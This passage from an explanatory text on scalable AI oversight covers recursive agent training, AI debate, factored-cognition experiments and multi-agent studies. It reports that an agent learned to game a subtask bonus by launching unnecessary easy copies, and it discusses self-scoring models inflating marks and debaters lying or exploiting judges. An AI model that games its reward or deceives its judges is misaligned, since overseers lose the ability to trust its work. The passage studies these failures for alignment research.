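On all three benchmarks, agents trained this way did better than agents working alone. In a game where players craft items from other items, they solved 96 per cent of tasks, compared with 73 per cent for a single agent with the same large context window. On questions about very long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* sessions, their average score was 0.32, compared with 0.20. They answered 40 per cent of 50 difficult web-research questions, compared with 24 per cent.

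Only the crafting game had a program that could check every subtask. For the transcripts and the web research, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each copy had succeeded. The improvement in final scores suggests that its judgements were useful for training, but does not show how often they were right.

Even accurate judgements can reward the wrong thing. In a separate experiment on the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of solved subtasks instead of the average score. Solving ten easy subtasks would then add 4 points to an agent's reward, while solving its own task would add only 1. The agent learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps. Using the average removed the reward for quantity and kept training stable, but a single unnecessary subtask, if solved, still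 earns the same bonus as an essential one.

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) object to RAO and similar methods because the subtasks an agent invents rarely have a ground-truth check, and a reward for solving them does not show that they were the right subtasks to create. Their method, SERA, trains judging and task-splitting separately.

Before delegating a subtask, the agent writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for success that it can't change after seeing the result. Another copy of the model uses the rubric to score the finished work, giving zero if the subtask was not completed. Since the same model writes the criteria, does the work and scores it, it could learn to give itself high marks. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran some subtasks several times, had a program or an outside language model identify the successful attempts, and rewarded rubrics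 that ranked these above the failures.

The agent receives credit for splitting a task according to how much of the work it delegated. If a delegated subtask accounts for six of the eight lowest-level pieces of work in the tree, the agent receives 6/8 = 0.75 when the whole task succeeds and nothing when it fails.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in the crafting game and in a second text game that requires coordination between agents. Each figure is an average over three runs.

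| Training signal | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| RAO, success or failure of each subtask | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Scores from untrained rubrics | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Scores from trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained rubrics and credit for splitting (SERA) | 74.3 | 65.1 |

Training the rubrics made the largest difference in the coordination game, where rubrics from an untrained model were no better than pass-or-fail judgements. It also reduced the need for outside supervision, as the full method called the outside judge about 36,000 times, compared with 148,000 for RAO.

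The evidence on splitting is more mixed. Credit for splitting raised success on the hardest coordination tasks from 5 to 23 per cent, but lowered it on medium tasks from 93 to 85 per cent and did not improve the average in the crafting game. The full method's average in the coordination game varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model, with four billion parameters, on these two artificial benchmarks.

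Credit for splitting also measures how much work a subtask covers, not whether it was the right subtask. An agent could increase its share by splitting the same work into more pieces. The credit is tied to good decisions because the agent receives it only when the whole task succeeds, which a program can check in both games. A person supervising a research project or a transit plan has no such program. Lyu and colleagues leave to future work tasks whose final result cannot be checked exactly.

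## Debate: judging the one step in dispute

In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, each attacking the other's claims, and a person judges the one claim on which the argument ends. The person does not split up the question or score a finished piece of work.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob. Each reads the question and gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win.

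Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model. This keeps them evenly matched, and each gets a stronger opponent as the model improves. The debate is only needed for training, so afterwards a user can ask a question and take the model's opening answer. Since people don't have time to judge every training debate, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in reward modeling.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate in which the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind after each statement, so the debate shouldn't stop just because the judge feels sure. It ends when one debater resigns because they have nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.

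If Alice were to respond to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, because she has abandoned Alaska. This rule is meant for debaters at the end of training, when each should already open with the best answer it has. It would be a strange rule for a conversation between people, who are supposed to learn from each other.

Each debater chooses what to argue, and Irving and colleagues hope that both will choose to be honest. This depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds for a given judge and kind of question, honesty is the best way to win. They say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter.

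A debater can answer that the question is too hard to settle, but has to defend that answer too. Suppose the debaters have 100 statements to establish who wins from some position in Go, and Alice says the game will take too long. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. The judge has to accept some answers like Alice's but not all of them, because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

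### Why one path can be enough

If all the parts of an argument must be true and its conclusion is false, at least one part is false, and Bob can dispute that part. Alice then has to support it with further parts, at least one of which is also false, and Bob disputes that one. They eventually reach a false atomic claim, which the judge can recognise. If Alice's whole argument is correct, Bob has no false atomic claim to show the judge.

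If one of the 10,000 atomic claims in a tree is false, a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly miss it. An opponent who knows where it is can point the judge to it. The judge can then skip the other 9,999, because the opponent had every reason to pick one of them if it had been a better target.

One flaw therefore has to be enough to lose. In competitive debating, people lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, but here Alice can ignore everything Bob said except his weakest point. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, a judge may still believe the moving one after Alice has exposed the other. Conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence also need special treatment, because each piece is easy to attack. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident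 they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

Sometimes the judge doesn't have to make the check. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people look at a photo of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each debater can reveal one pixel per game. They can claim anything about the other pixels, but if one debater lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win. If the other debater doesn't reveal it, they have in effect admitted that the claim is true. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent the details.

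Amplification has no such shortcut, because a wrong answer anywhere in the tree can affect the result and nobody is assigned to look for it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described amplification as imitating every part of the tree, while debaters keep the tree in their heads and show the judge one path through it. This also makes debate easier to test with people. You need 30 people to imitate a tree of 30 questions in which nobody knows the whole context, but a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

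Debate also doesn't rely on a person to think of good subquestions. Suppose you want to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations and can compare any two. In a debate, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if it exists, so two statements are enough. Amplification would need something like a knockout tournament, with ten rounds of comparisons. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could get the same advantage by training the model that writes the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make the two methods nearly the same.

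The drawback is that the judge depends on the opponent to raise the relevant criticisms. Barnes also told Filan that debate would be very inefficient at extracting rules of thumb that a model may rely on because they worked on all its training data. The debaters can't break the argument for such a rule into smaller claims that the judge could check without going through the data.

### Counting the primes below a million

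Irving and colleagues illustrate the search for a false part with a dispute over the number of primes in a large range. According to *How Many Primes are There?*, there are 78,498 primes below 1,000,000, with 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,960 above it. Suppose Alice claims the total is 78,499. To check this directly, the judge might have to test a million numbers.

Instead, Alice has to give a separate count for each half of the range. The judge adds the two counts, and Alice loses at once if they don't come to 78,499. If they do, at least one of them must be false, because the correct counts add up to 78,498. Say Alice is truthful about the lower half and claims 36,961 primes for the upper half. Bob disputes the upper half, Alice splits it in two, and they repeat the process.

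| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 999,999 | 78,499 | 78,498 |
| 1 | 500,000 to 999,999 | 36,961 | 36,960 |
| 16 | 999,984 to 999,999 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 999,996 to 999,999 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 999,997 only | 1 | 0 |

After 20 halvings, Alice has to claim that 999,997 is prime. The judge can test this with a short program, or Bob can point out that the number equals 757 × 1,321. The judge has done 20 additions and checked one number. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true counts at every halving, and Bob would have ended up denying a fact about a single number.

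The example resembles a real case. A distributed computing project led by Xavier Gourdon stopped counting the primes below 10^23 after finding an error of at least one in the calculation. A debate over that total would take 77 halvings, so the judge would do only about four times as much work as for a million.

Debate does not reduce the debaters' work in the same way, because Bob can dispute the correct half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps that grows roughly with the square root of the range. For a range of 10^23, that square root is about 300 billion.

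### What debate could settle in principle

Counting primes is a PSPACE problem. Irving and colleagues show that for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge, H, for which a debate with a polynomial number of statements gives the correct answer, provided both debaters play optimally.

A judge who works alone in polynomial time can solve only problems in P, the class that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, because she can propose a solution for the judge to check. Each further statement adds another switch between "there is" and "for every", as each helper does in recursive reward modeling. With a fixed number of statements, debate reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

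The proof relies on the standard result that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten as one long sentence of the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move such that for every further reply, and so on, the check H passes". Alice chooses the moves, Bob chooses the replies, and the judge runs H once at the end. Alice can force a win if the sentence is true and Bob can if it is false, so if both play optimally, the judge can tell from the winner whether the sentence is true.

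Such a sentence can describe a very long computation. An algorithm with a polynomial amount of memory can run for 2^n steps, too many to write down, but the contents of its memory at any one moment are short. The debaters can therefore reach a single step in n rounds of halving. In each round, Alice states what the memory holds at the midpoint and Bob picks a half. In the proof, this is written as "there is a midpoint such that, for either half Bob picks, there is another midpoint", and so on.

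Barnes and colleagues point out that this works only if the judge can read a full description of the memory. If the description is too long, Alice can keep it vague and reinterpret it later. Going beyond PSPACE takes an extra mechanism such as cross-examination, in which Bob questions a saved copy of Alice that has no access to the later part of the debate. Otherwise PSPACE is the limit, because an algorithm can work out who wins by going through the possible debates one at a time, remembering only the current one.

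The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later replaces the second assumption with polynomial-time debaters. The theorem also lets you choose the judge to suit the problem, whereas a human judge may not be able to carry out the check a particular problem needs. Still, the theorem rules out the general objection that feedback from a weak judge can never train a system to do anything much harder than the judge could check alone.

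Optimal play is a strong assumption even for debaters with plenty of computing power. Irving and colleagues describe how training might cycle. Both debaters would learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then one would start lying again and win for a while. Self-play has produced excellent Go players, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees it will converge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out how a developer might use debate in an argument that an AI system is safe. In a forum post about the sketch, they list "exploration guarantees" among the key assumptions, meaning that something must ensure debaters try every part of the game during training.

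### The first experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one.

The researchers had trained the judge on random pixels from the digits' strokes. It recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels and 48.2 per cent from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time with six and 85.2 per cent with four.

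These figures are for games in which the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar didn't have to name one and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Holding debaters to their first answer matters a lot, which is also why Alice can't switch to Hawaii in the holiday debate.

The liar did best when claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke. The easiest way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal a blank spot where the 8 would have a line, but the rules did not allow this.

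The result shows that competition can select better evidence than chance, even when half of it comes from a liar. It is weaker evidence about arguments in words, because debaters can make false statements but could reveal only genuine pixels here. A search program also chose the debaters' moves, so they did not learn to debate. It tried 10,000 continuations for each move and had full access to the judge, which made the debaters closer to the theorem's ideal players than to a trained model.

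### How much the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem limits the judge to polynomial time, but that allows n³ steps, which can still be far more than a person will ever read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits the judge must read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must read to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The judge can choose each bit based on the bits already read.

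Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main tool is the *single-step challenge*. Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Unlike in the prime-counting game, Alice commits to everything at once, so Bob can go directly to the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, but Barnes and colleagues use that name for the questioning of saved copies.

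Complexity theorists used similar methods before anyone applied them to AI safety. In *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012), one player writes out a machine's run and the other marks a place where one state doesn't follow from the one before it. In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012), the judge of a debate about any PSPACE problem needs only logarithmic memory.

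Suppose the computation is a circuit with 2^20 (1,048,576) gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice says the circuit outputs 0 on a particular input, and Bob says it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named. With 2^20 gates, this takes 20 bits.
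4. The judge reads what Alice wrote for that gate, which is 1 bit, and for its two inputs, which is 2 bits.

The judge has read 23 bits and can now tell whether the gate is wrong. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

Checking the three bits at one gate is enough because a wrong final output requires an error at some gate. The first gates take their inputs from the original input, which the judge can look up. If every gate's value follows from its inputs, then the first gates are right, so the gates they feed into are right, and so on up to the final output. So if the true output is 1 and Alice wrote 0, the value of at least one gate doesn't follow from its inputs. If she writes 1 for the final gate while still claiming the output is 0, Bob can point to that gate because it contradicts her claim. If she has told the truth throughout, every gate Bob could name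 will pass.

Writing everything out can save the judge a lot of reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a game in which the debaters trace a path from the circuit's output back to one bit of the input, taking turns to choose which wire to follow. The judge reads every choice and then the input bit. For a circuit with a million gates and 1,000 layers, the judge could have to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the single-step challenge.

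The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. In the 2018 theorem, the judge ends the debate by running a polynomial-time check, which one can write as a circuit with polynomially many gates. Alice can fill in that circuit too, so the judge has to verify only one of its gates. For any problem in PSPACE, the judge therefore needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, n. The exact result is that a logarithmic number of bits is enough if and only if the problem is in PSPACE/poly, which also allows the algorithm some fixed extra information for each input length.

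It's impossible to do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones already read, has fewer than 2^k possible places to look. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so k must be at least log n. Letting the judge choose at random, and requiring them to be right only two-thirds of the time, lowers this minimum by at most 3 bits.

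For a problem that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs a minimum of roughly 20 queries. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. If the judge's check takes n³ gates, where n is the number of input bits, the bound is 60 + 3 = 63 queries, which is still remarkably few for a computation with a billion billion gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of this length needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general claim.

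But debate query complexity measures only what the judge reads. In the example where the judge reads 23 bits, Alice writes more than a million, and the definition doesn't limit the transcript's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debaters can leave out any round the judge would never look at, so a debate with k queries needs at most 2^k rounds, or about 8.4 million for 23 queries.

Every bit also counts equally, which makes sense for circuits but less so for people. Reading a 0 or a 1 takes no thought, and everyone in the model already knows how the circuit is wired, but a step in a legal or scientific argument may take a page to state and an afternoon to assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would affect the total and whether debates between real language models show anything like this logarithmic growth.

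The definition doesn't count the debaters' work either, because it assumes they have unlimited computing power. This hardly matters with a million gates, since Bob can recompute every gate and compare his results with Alice's. If the computation were too long for him to repeat, the judge would still need to read only a few dozen bits, but Bob might know that Alice's answer is wrong without knowing which gate to name.

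## Lost context: subquestions that cannot be understood alone

*Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks. Ought wanted to find out whether contributors could solve difficult problems this way without knowing the whole problem. In the strict version, each task is self-contained, so someone could help with a hard physics problem without seeing it or even knowing that it was about physics. Ordinary teamwork doesn't require tasks to be this self-contained, because everyone on a team usually knows what the team is working on.

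Amplification depends on this hypothesis more than the other schemes do. The person has to find useful subquestions before anyone knows the answer, and can learn from their helpers only what fits into the replies. In recursive reward modeling and debate, the AI systems can solve the problem first, and it is split into subquestions only to check the answer.

An exercise in linear algebra shows how much easier the debaters' position is. The task is to prove that no linear map T on seven-dimensional real space makes T² + T + I nilpotent. (I is the map that leaves everything unchanged, and a map is nilpotent if applying it enough times sends everything to zero.) Finding the proof takes a fair amount of linear algebra, but a judge can check one of its steps, λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, with school algebra.

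### What gets lost

Sometimes the person answering a subquestion lacks a fact they need. In an experiment by Ought (2020), people assessed claims about a film review from short quotes. One claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists, and the quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. Many false claims similarly seemed more than 60 per cent likely given the quote, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review. It was hard to correct the impression with another 200-character quote when the relevant context was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

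*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formal condition for avoiding this problem. It calls subtasks independent if each agent can complete its own from what it observes, without knowing the answers to the others. An agent that can't tell two situations apart has to act the same way in both, so if they call for different actions, it will choose badly in at least one. A legal review, a security review and a cost estimate for the same supplier are largely independent. They stop being independent if the security reviewer discovers that the supplier stores its data abroad, since different laws may then apply.

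A subquestion can also depend on concepts that take a long time to learn. A helper working on the algebra exercise can look up "nilpotent" in a minute. But the proof begins by looking for an eigenvalue (a number λ for which T multiplies some nonzero vector by λ), and learning to try that takes much longer. Students learn it by solving many easier problems. A tree of people with 15 minutes each would have to replace that experience with written instructions that every newcomer could follow.

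The hardest thing to pass on may be the insight into which way of splitting a problem is useful. Someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes might start by asking how far apart primes can be, and make no progress. After some failed attempts, they might ask instead how to find a prime that isn't on a given finite list. (Any prime factor of the list's product plus 1 is such a prime.) They could have asked a helper which question to ask, but the helper would then have had to do most of the work of finding the proof.

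A toy model shows why this could matter. Suppose each answered subquestion improves your understanding of a problem by 10 per cent and so helps you choose the next one. You would understand the problem 2.6 times as well after ten subquestions, and almost 14,000 times as well after a hundred. A mathematician working alone for months can alternate between asking and answering thousands of times, but a person in the tree can do so only a few times. Each reply from a helper may add much more than one of the mathematician's own steps. But the helpers have the same limit, so many people working briefly may not achieve what one person could over months, even if their total thinking time is large.

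### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought tested a loose form of factored cognition between September and November 2018, in an experiment called Relay. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One task is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and started on the code. After ten minutes they had to stop, and a newcomer took over the notes and code. This continued until someone found the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

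Ought (2018) reports that 98 people signed up and that players made 281 attempts at 40 problems, working for about 47 hours in total. They solved four of the problems.

Ought expected one of its players to need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Relay's players together spent an average of about 70 minutes on each problem, so a lone programmer might not have solved all 40 in that time either. The players spread their attempts unevenly, and 15 problems got fewer than five attempts. Ought did not run a comparison group working alone, and some of its players couldn't have solved these problems even without the time limit. Relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for people new to it, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

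In the longest chain, 41 players took turns without solving the problem, probably in part because of a single wrong line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both a complex problem and a long program in ten minutes. On other problems, newcomers opened a ten-page document and spent most of their turn reading it. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. Players also seemed to help the next person by spending part of their turn restating the problem more simply or writing tests for the parts they had finished.

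These players lost context even though each could read the original problem and all the earlier notes. A copy in amplification may see only its subquestion, so relay was easier in this respect. But relay players had to work one after another, and could not split a problem into parts and give each to a different person.

### Reading questions and film reviews

Ought used trees in its other experiments. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. In most sessions, each person had 90 seconds to work on a question or subquestion. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished few in their one-hour sessions. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably, but thought the experiments had probably not reached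 the hard part of factored cognition.

In 2019, Ought switched from splitting up the work of producing answers to splitting up the work of evaluating them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that any interesting task required an extremely large tree of subquestions. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge used the same procedure to decide which expert's reply was honest.

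These trees grew too large as well. One reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and had not produced an answer after more than two months. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else, which made the procedure more like debate. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought's 2020 film-review experiment used small argument trees. An expert read a review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotes. Another expert added quotes against the claim. Each judge then saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. If the judges thought any step was probably invalid, Ought counted the claim as false.

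Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method classified 69 per cent of 49 claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results. With three other versions of the rule, accuracy was 67, 59 and 55 per cent. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

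Ought also examined the errors under one version of the rule. It had accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges hadn't noticed that part of the claim lacked evidence. It had rejected 12 true claims, and in six the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes the small miseries of a character called Ruth: an old racist, a traffic jam, a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about whether the reviewer likes the film, but the paragraph as a whole is positive, which a short quote can't convey.

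After this experiment, Ought turned to forecasting and later to Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Work with early language models gave some evidence that splitting questions can help when the right split is obvious. Ought used GPT-2 to build a system that broke up questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?", searched Google for an answer to each part, and combined the answers. It answered about 30 per cent of such questions correctly.

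EleutherAI, an open AI research group, tested GPT-3 on two kinds of arithmetic problems, nested and branched. Nested problems were expressions such as (3 + (6 − 2) × 5) × 2. The model either answered directly or simplified the expression in steps: (3 + 4 × 5) × 2, then (3 + 20) × 2, then 23 × 2, then 46. Branched problems used functions defined in terms of other functions. In the split version, GPT-3 first listed the simpler values it needed, then worked them out in separate queries and combined them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

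| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, direct | Branched, split | Branched, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as the problems grew, because one wrong step often spoiled the answer. To check whether the model simply benefited from writing a longer response, EleutherAI added blank space to the direct version of the nested problems, and accuracy went down.

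Only the branched problems test whether a part can be solved on its own, because GPT-3 solved each nested problem in one continuous response, with the earlier steps still in its context. The branched problems were also easy to separate, since a query for f(3) needs only the definition of f and the number 3, and the examples in the prompt showed GPT-3 how to find the parts.

Word problems gave GPT-3 no such help. On a multiple-choice set where guessing would get 20 per cent right, it scored between 20.8 and 22.5 per cent, with or without worked examples. EleutherAI suggested that the examples did not show how to turn the story into a calculation. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but a model can still be bad at splitting a problem into steps even if it carries out given steps well.

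### Do people factor problems badly?

In a 2022 piece, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at breaking problems into subproblems, and that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people should know this. He described the piece as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions.

Wentworth compares HCH, the unlimited tree of people behind amplification, to an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders of HCH reply that everyone in the tree would be trying to help. He answers that most real bureaucrats are too, and their organisations still work badly because coordinating people is difficult. He also worries that if people pass whatever they find most compelling up the tree, persuasive mistakes can spread further than less compelling truths, even when nobody intends to deceive.

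Wentworth's best example is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. People have had this problem for centuries, along with strong financial reasons to solve it. An engineer who shared his doubts gave a similar example from product design, where the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the algorithm, which someone given only the laser question can't discover.

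One reply, which Christiano and colleagues had already given, is that organisations benefit from dividing labour and often outperform individuals. Wentworth agrees that many problems can be factored, as assembly lines show. But a hundred people who accomplish more than one person may only be working a hundred times as many hours, and some of them may each be doing a large, connected piece of the work. Amplification needs everyone's piece to be small, and Wentworth thinks a single crucial subproblem that people can't split would make it fail.

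Other researchers replied that copies of a model, unlike employees, have no office politics and can all learn an elaborate set of working rules at once, because developers train only one model. Wentworth accepted the point about training, but thought it should then be central to the proposals, and that researchers should test such rules with people now. He was less convinced that shared goals would solve much. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

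The proposed trees are also far larger than any organisation. After 100 rounds in which each person can ask two subquestions, the model would be imitating a tree of roughly 2^100 people, or about 10^30. Such a tree could use strategies that no company can. Wentworth objected that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so anyone who claims that this trend reverses at an enormous size needs a specific argument for it.

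An experiment's size also limits what its failure can prove. Before Relay began, one critic of Wentworth's argument had predicted that a hard problem might take more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, which would have required about 1,500 players. He was still fairly optimistic about amplification, so Relay's failure gave him little reason to change his mind. This defence is reasonable, but if factored cognition only works in trees too large to run with people, experiments with people can't provide much support for it either.

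Ought's experiments test amplification's premise that people can always split a question and combine the answers correctly, but only for people with little practice who had minutes for each step. They provide little evidence about experts who have a week. Wentworth's examples involve experienced people with plenty of time, but they are anecdotes, and those people can't call on thousands of helpers. Neither the experiments nor the anecdotes test the separate premise that a model can learn to copy the amplified system.

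### Language models with divided information

Researchers can now run larger tests by giving the parts to language models. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the information needed for a task among several agents, which must communicate to solve it, and compares their success rate with that of one agent that receives everything. If the single agent solves 80 per cent of tasks and the team solves 60 per cent, the team's success rate is a quarter lower.

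Teams of two lost between 15 and 49 per cent, and on the two harder levels teams of 50 lost between 80 and 100 per cent. The difficulty of the tasks was not the main cause, because a single agent's success rate fell by only about 15 percentage points from the easiest level to the hardest. Larger teams also communicated less densely, although they needed to share more.

Losses from divided information also occur outside artificial tests such as Silo-Bench. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular systems for coordinating agents across more than 200 tasks. The gains over a single agent were often minimal. The study identified 14 kinds of failure, including agents making conflicting assumptions or passing on incomplete context, and better prompts alone did not fix them.

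A team can also appear better than a single agent because it does more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same thinking budget on questions that require several linked inferences, and the single agent did better. In theory, this is expected because messages between agents are made from the original context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. But if a single agent overlooks enough of the relevant material in a long context, a well-designed team can do better by picking that material out.

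The benefit of splitting therefore depends on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that subagents (agents that take on part of another agent's task) tended to help when the parts had few links, while a single agent was often better at tightly connected work. Using more agents or more levels of delegation did not consistently improve results. These findings are compatible with the gains from Recursive Agent Optimization, where one task was to craft items from ingredients that agents could make separately.

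These studies measure whether agents reach the right answer, not whether a person could check their work. A developer might accept a somewhat worse answer if its parts were easier to judge. But losing most of a model's performance would be a very large sacrifice, and a competitor could avoid it by giving the whole task to one agent. The judge would then have to assess that agent's work as a whole.

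### Putting the context back

The simplest way to restore missing facts is to give people access to shared material. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* proposes *pointers*, short labels that stand for something longer. A person might receive the task "Summarise the book #1", open #1, and find the first sentence and another pointer to the rest. They can also pass #1 to a helper without opening it. Without pointers, a group couldn't sort a list of a million items, because the list would be too long to include in the question.

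Pointers make the missing context available, but the judge has to know when to open them. A judge assessing the claim about high-school activists could look up the full review, but would only do so after suspecting that "kids" was misleading. A judge who opens every pointer to be safe ends up reading the whole review, so the subquestion is no longer small.

Another remedy is to put more context into each subquestion. After the sessions with a 90-second limit, Ought thought it might be better to limit how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters, than to rush them. Some AI systems now provide far more context. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), an agent creates subagents as needed, and each starts with the main agent's full context, including the reason for its task. The subagents run one at a time, and the system condenses the details of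 a subtask only after finishing it. But a person checking that subtask must either read the same long history or rely on a summary of it.

People could also reuse decompositions that have worked before, so that fewer people need the insight to find good ones themselves. This works very well in formal subjects. Derek Elkins at Ought built a prototype that recorded how a person split up questions. After he used it to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the recorded steps were enough to evaluate any other expression automatically.

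Ordinary questions are less uniform. One of Ought's numerical questions is how many cells there are in a tiny frog, and the suggested split is to divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. The same rule would give too high a number for another of its examples, how many dimes it would take to fill a bathtub, because coins leave gaps. A judge who sees only "divide the volume of #1 by the volume of #2" can't tell whether the rule applies. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* acknowledges that stored answers alone could never fully automate responses to new situations.

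With any of these remedies, everyone could do something sensible with the context they have and the whole could still fail. Ought suggested giving people a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers and letting them ask helpers to inspect it. But no helper can read a large tree alone, so they would have to split up the inspection too. *Networks of Workspaces* compares how large a tree can grow before it needs inspecting with how large a tree the inspection itself requires. If the second is larger, Ought writes, "we are in trouble", because the inspection would also need inspecting.

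## Dependent subclaims: parts that pass separately and fail together

A judge who has all the context they need can still approve every part of an argument for a false conclusion. Suppose an ice cube is floating in a glass of water filled to the brim, and Alice claims that the glass will overflow when the ice melts. Her reasons are that part of the ice is above the waterline and that all of it will become water in the glass. Both are true, but the glass won't overflow. A 100-gram ice cube has a volume of about 109 cubic centimetres, 100 of them under water. It melts into 100 cubic centimetres of water, just enough to fill the space it took up below the surface.

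If every atomic claim in a tree is true, and each set of parts implies the claim above it, the root claim is true. But someone has to check the implications as well as the parts, and words have to keep the same meaning throughout the tree. The guarantee also doesn't cover parts that are only probably true. Barnes and Christiano describe how dishonest debaters could exploit each of these gaps, and explain how they changed the rules of debate in response.

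### True statements that mislead together

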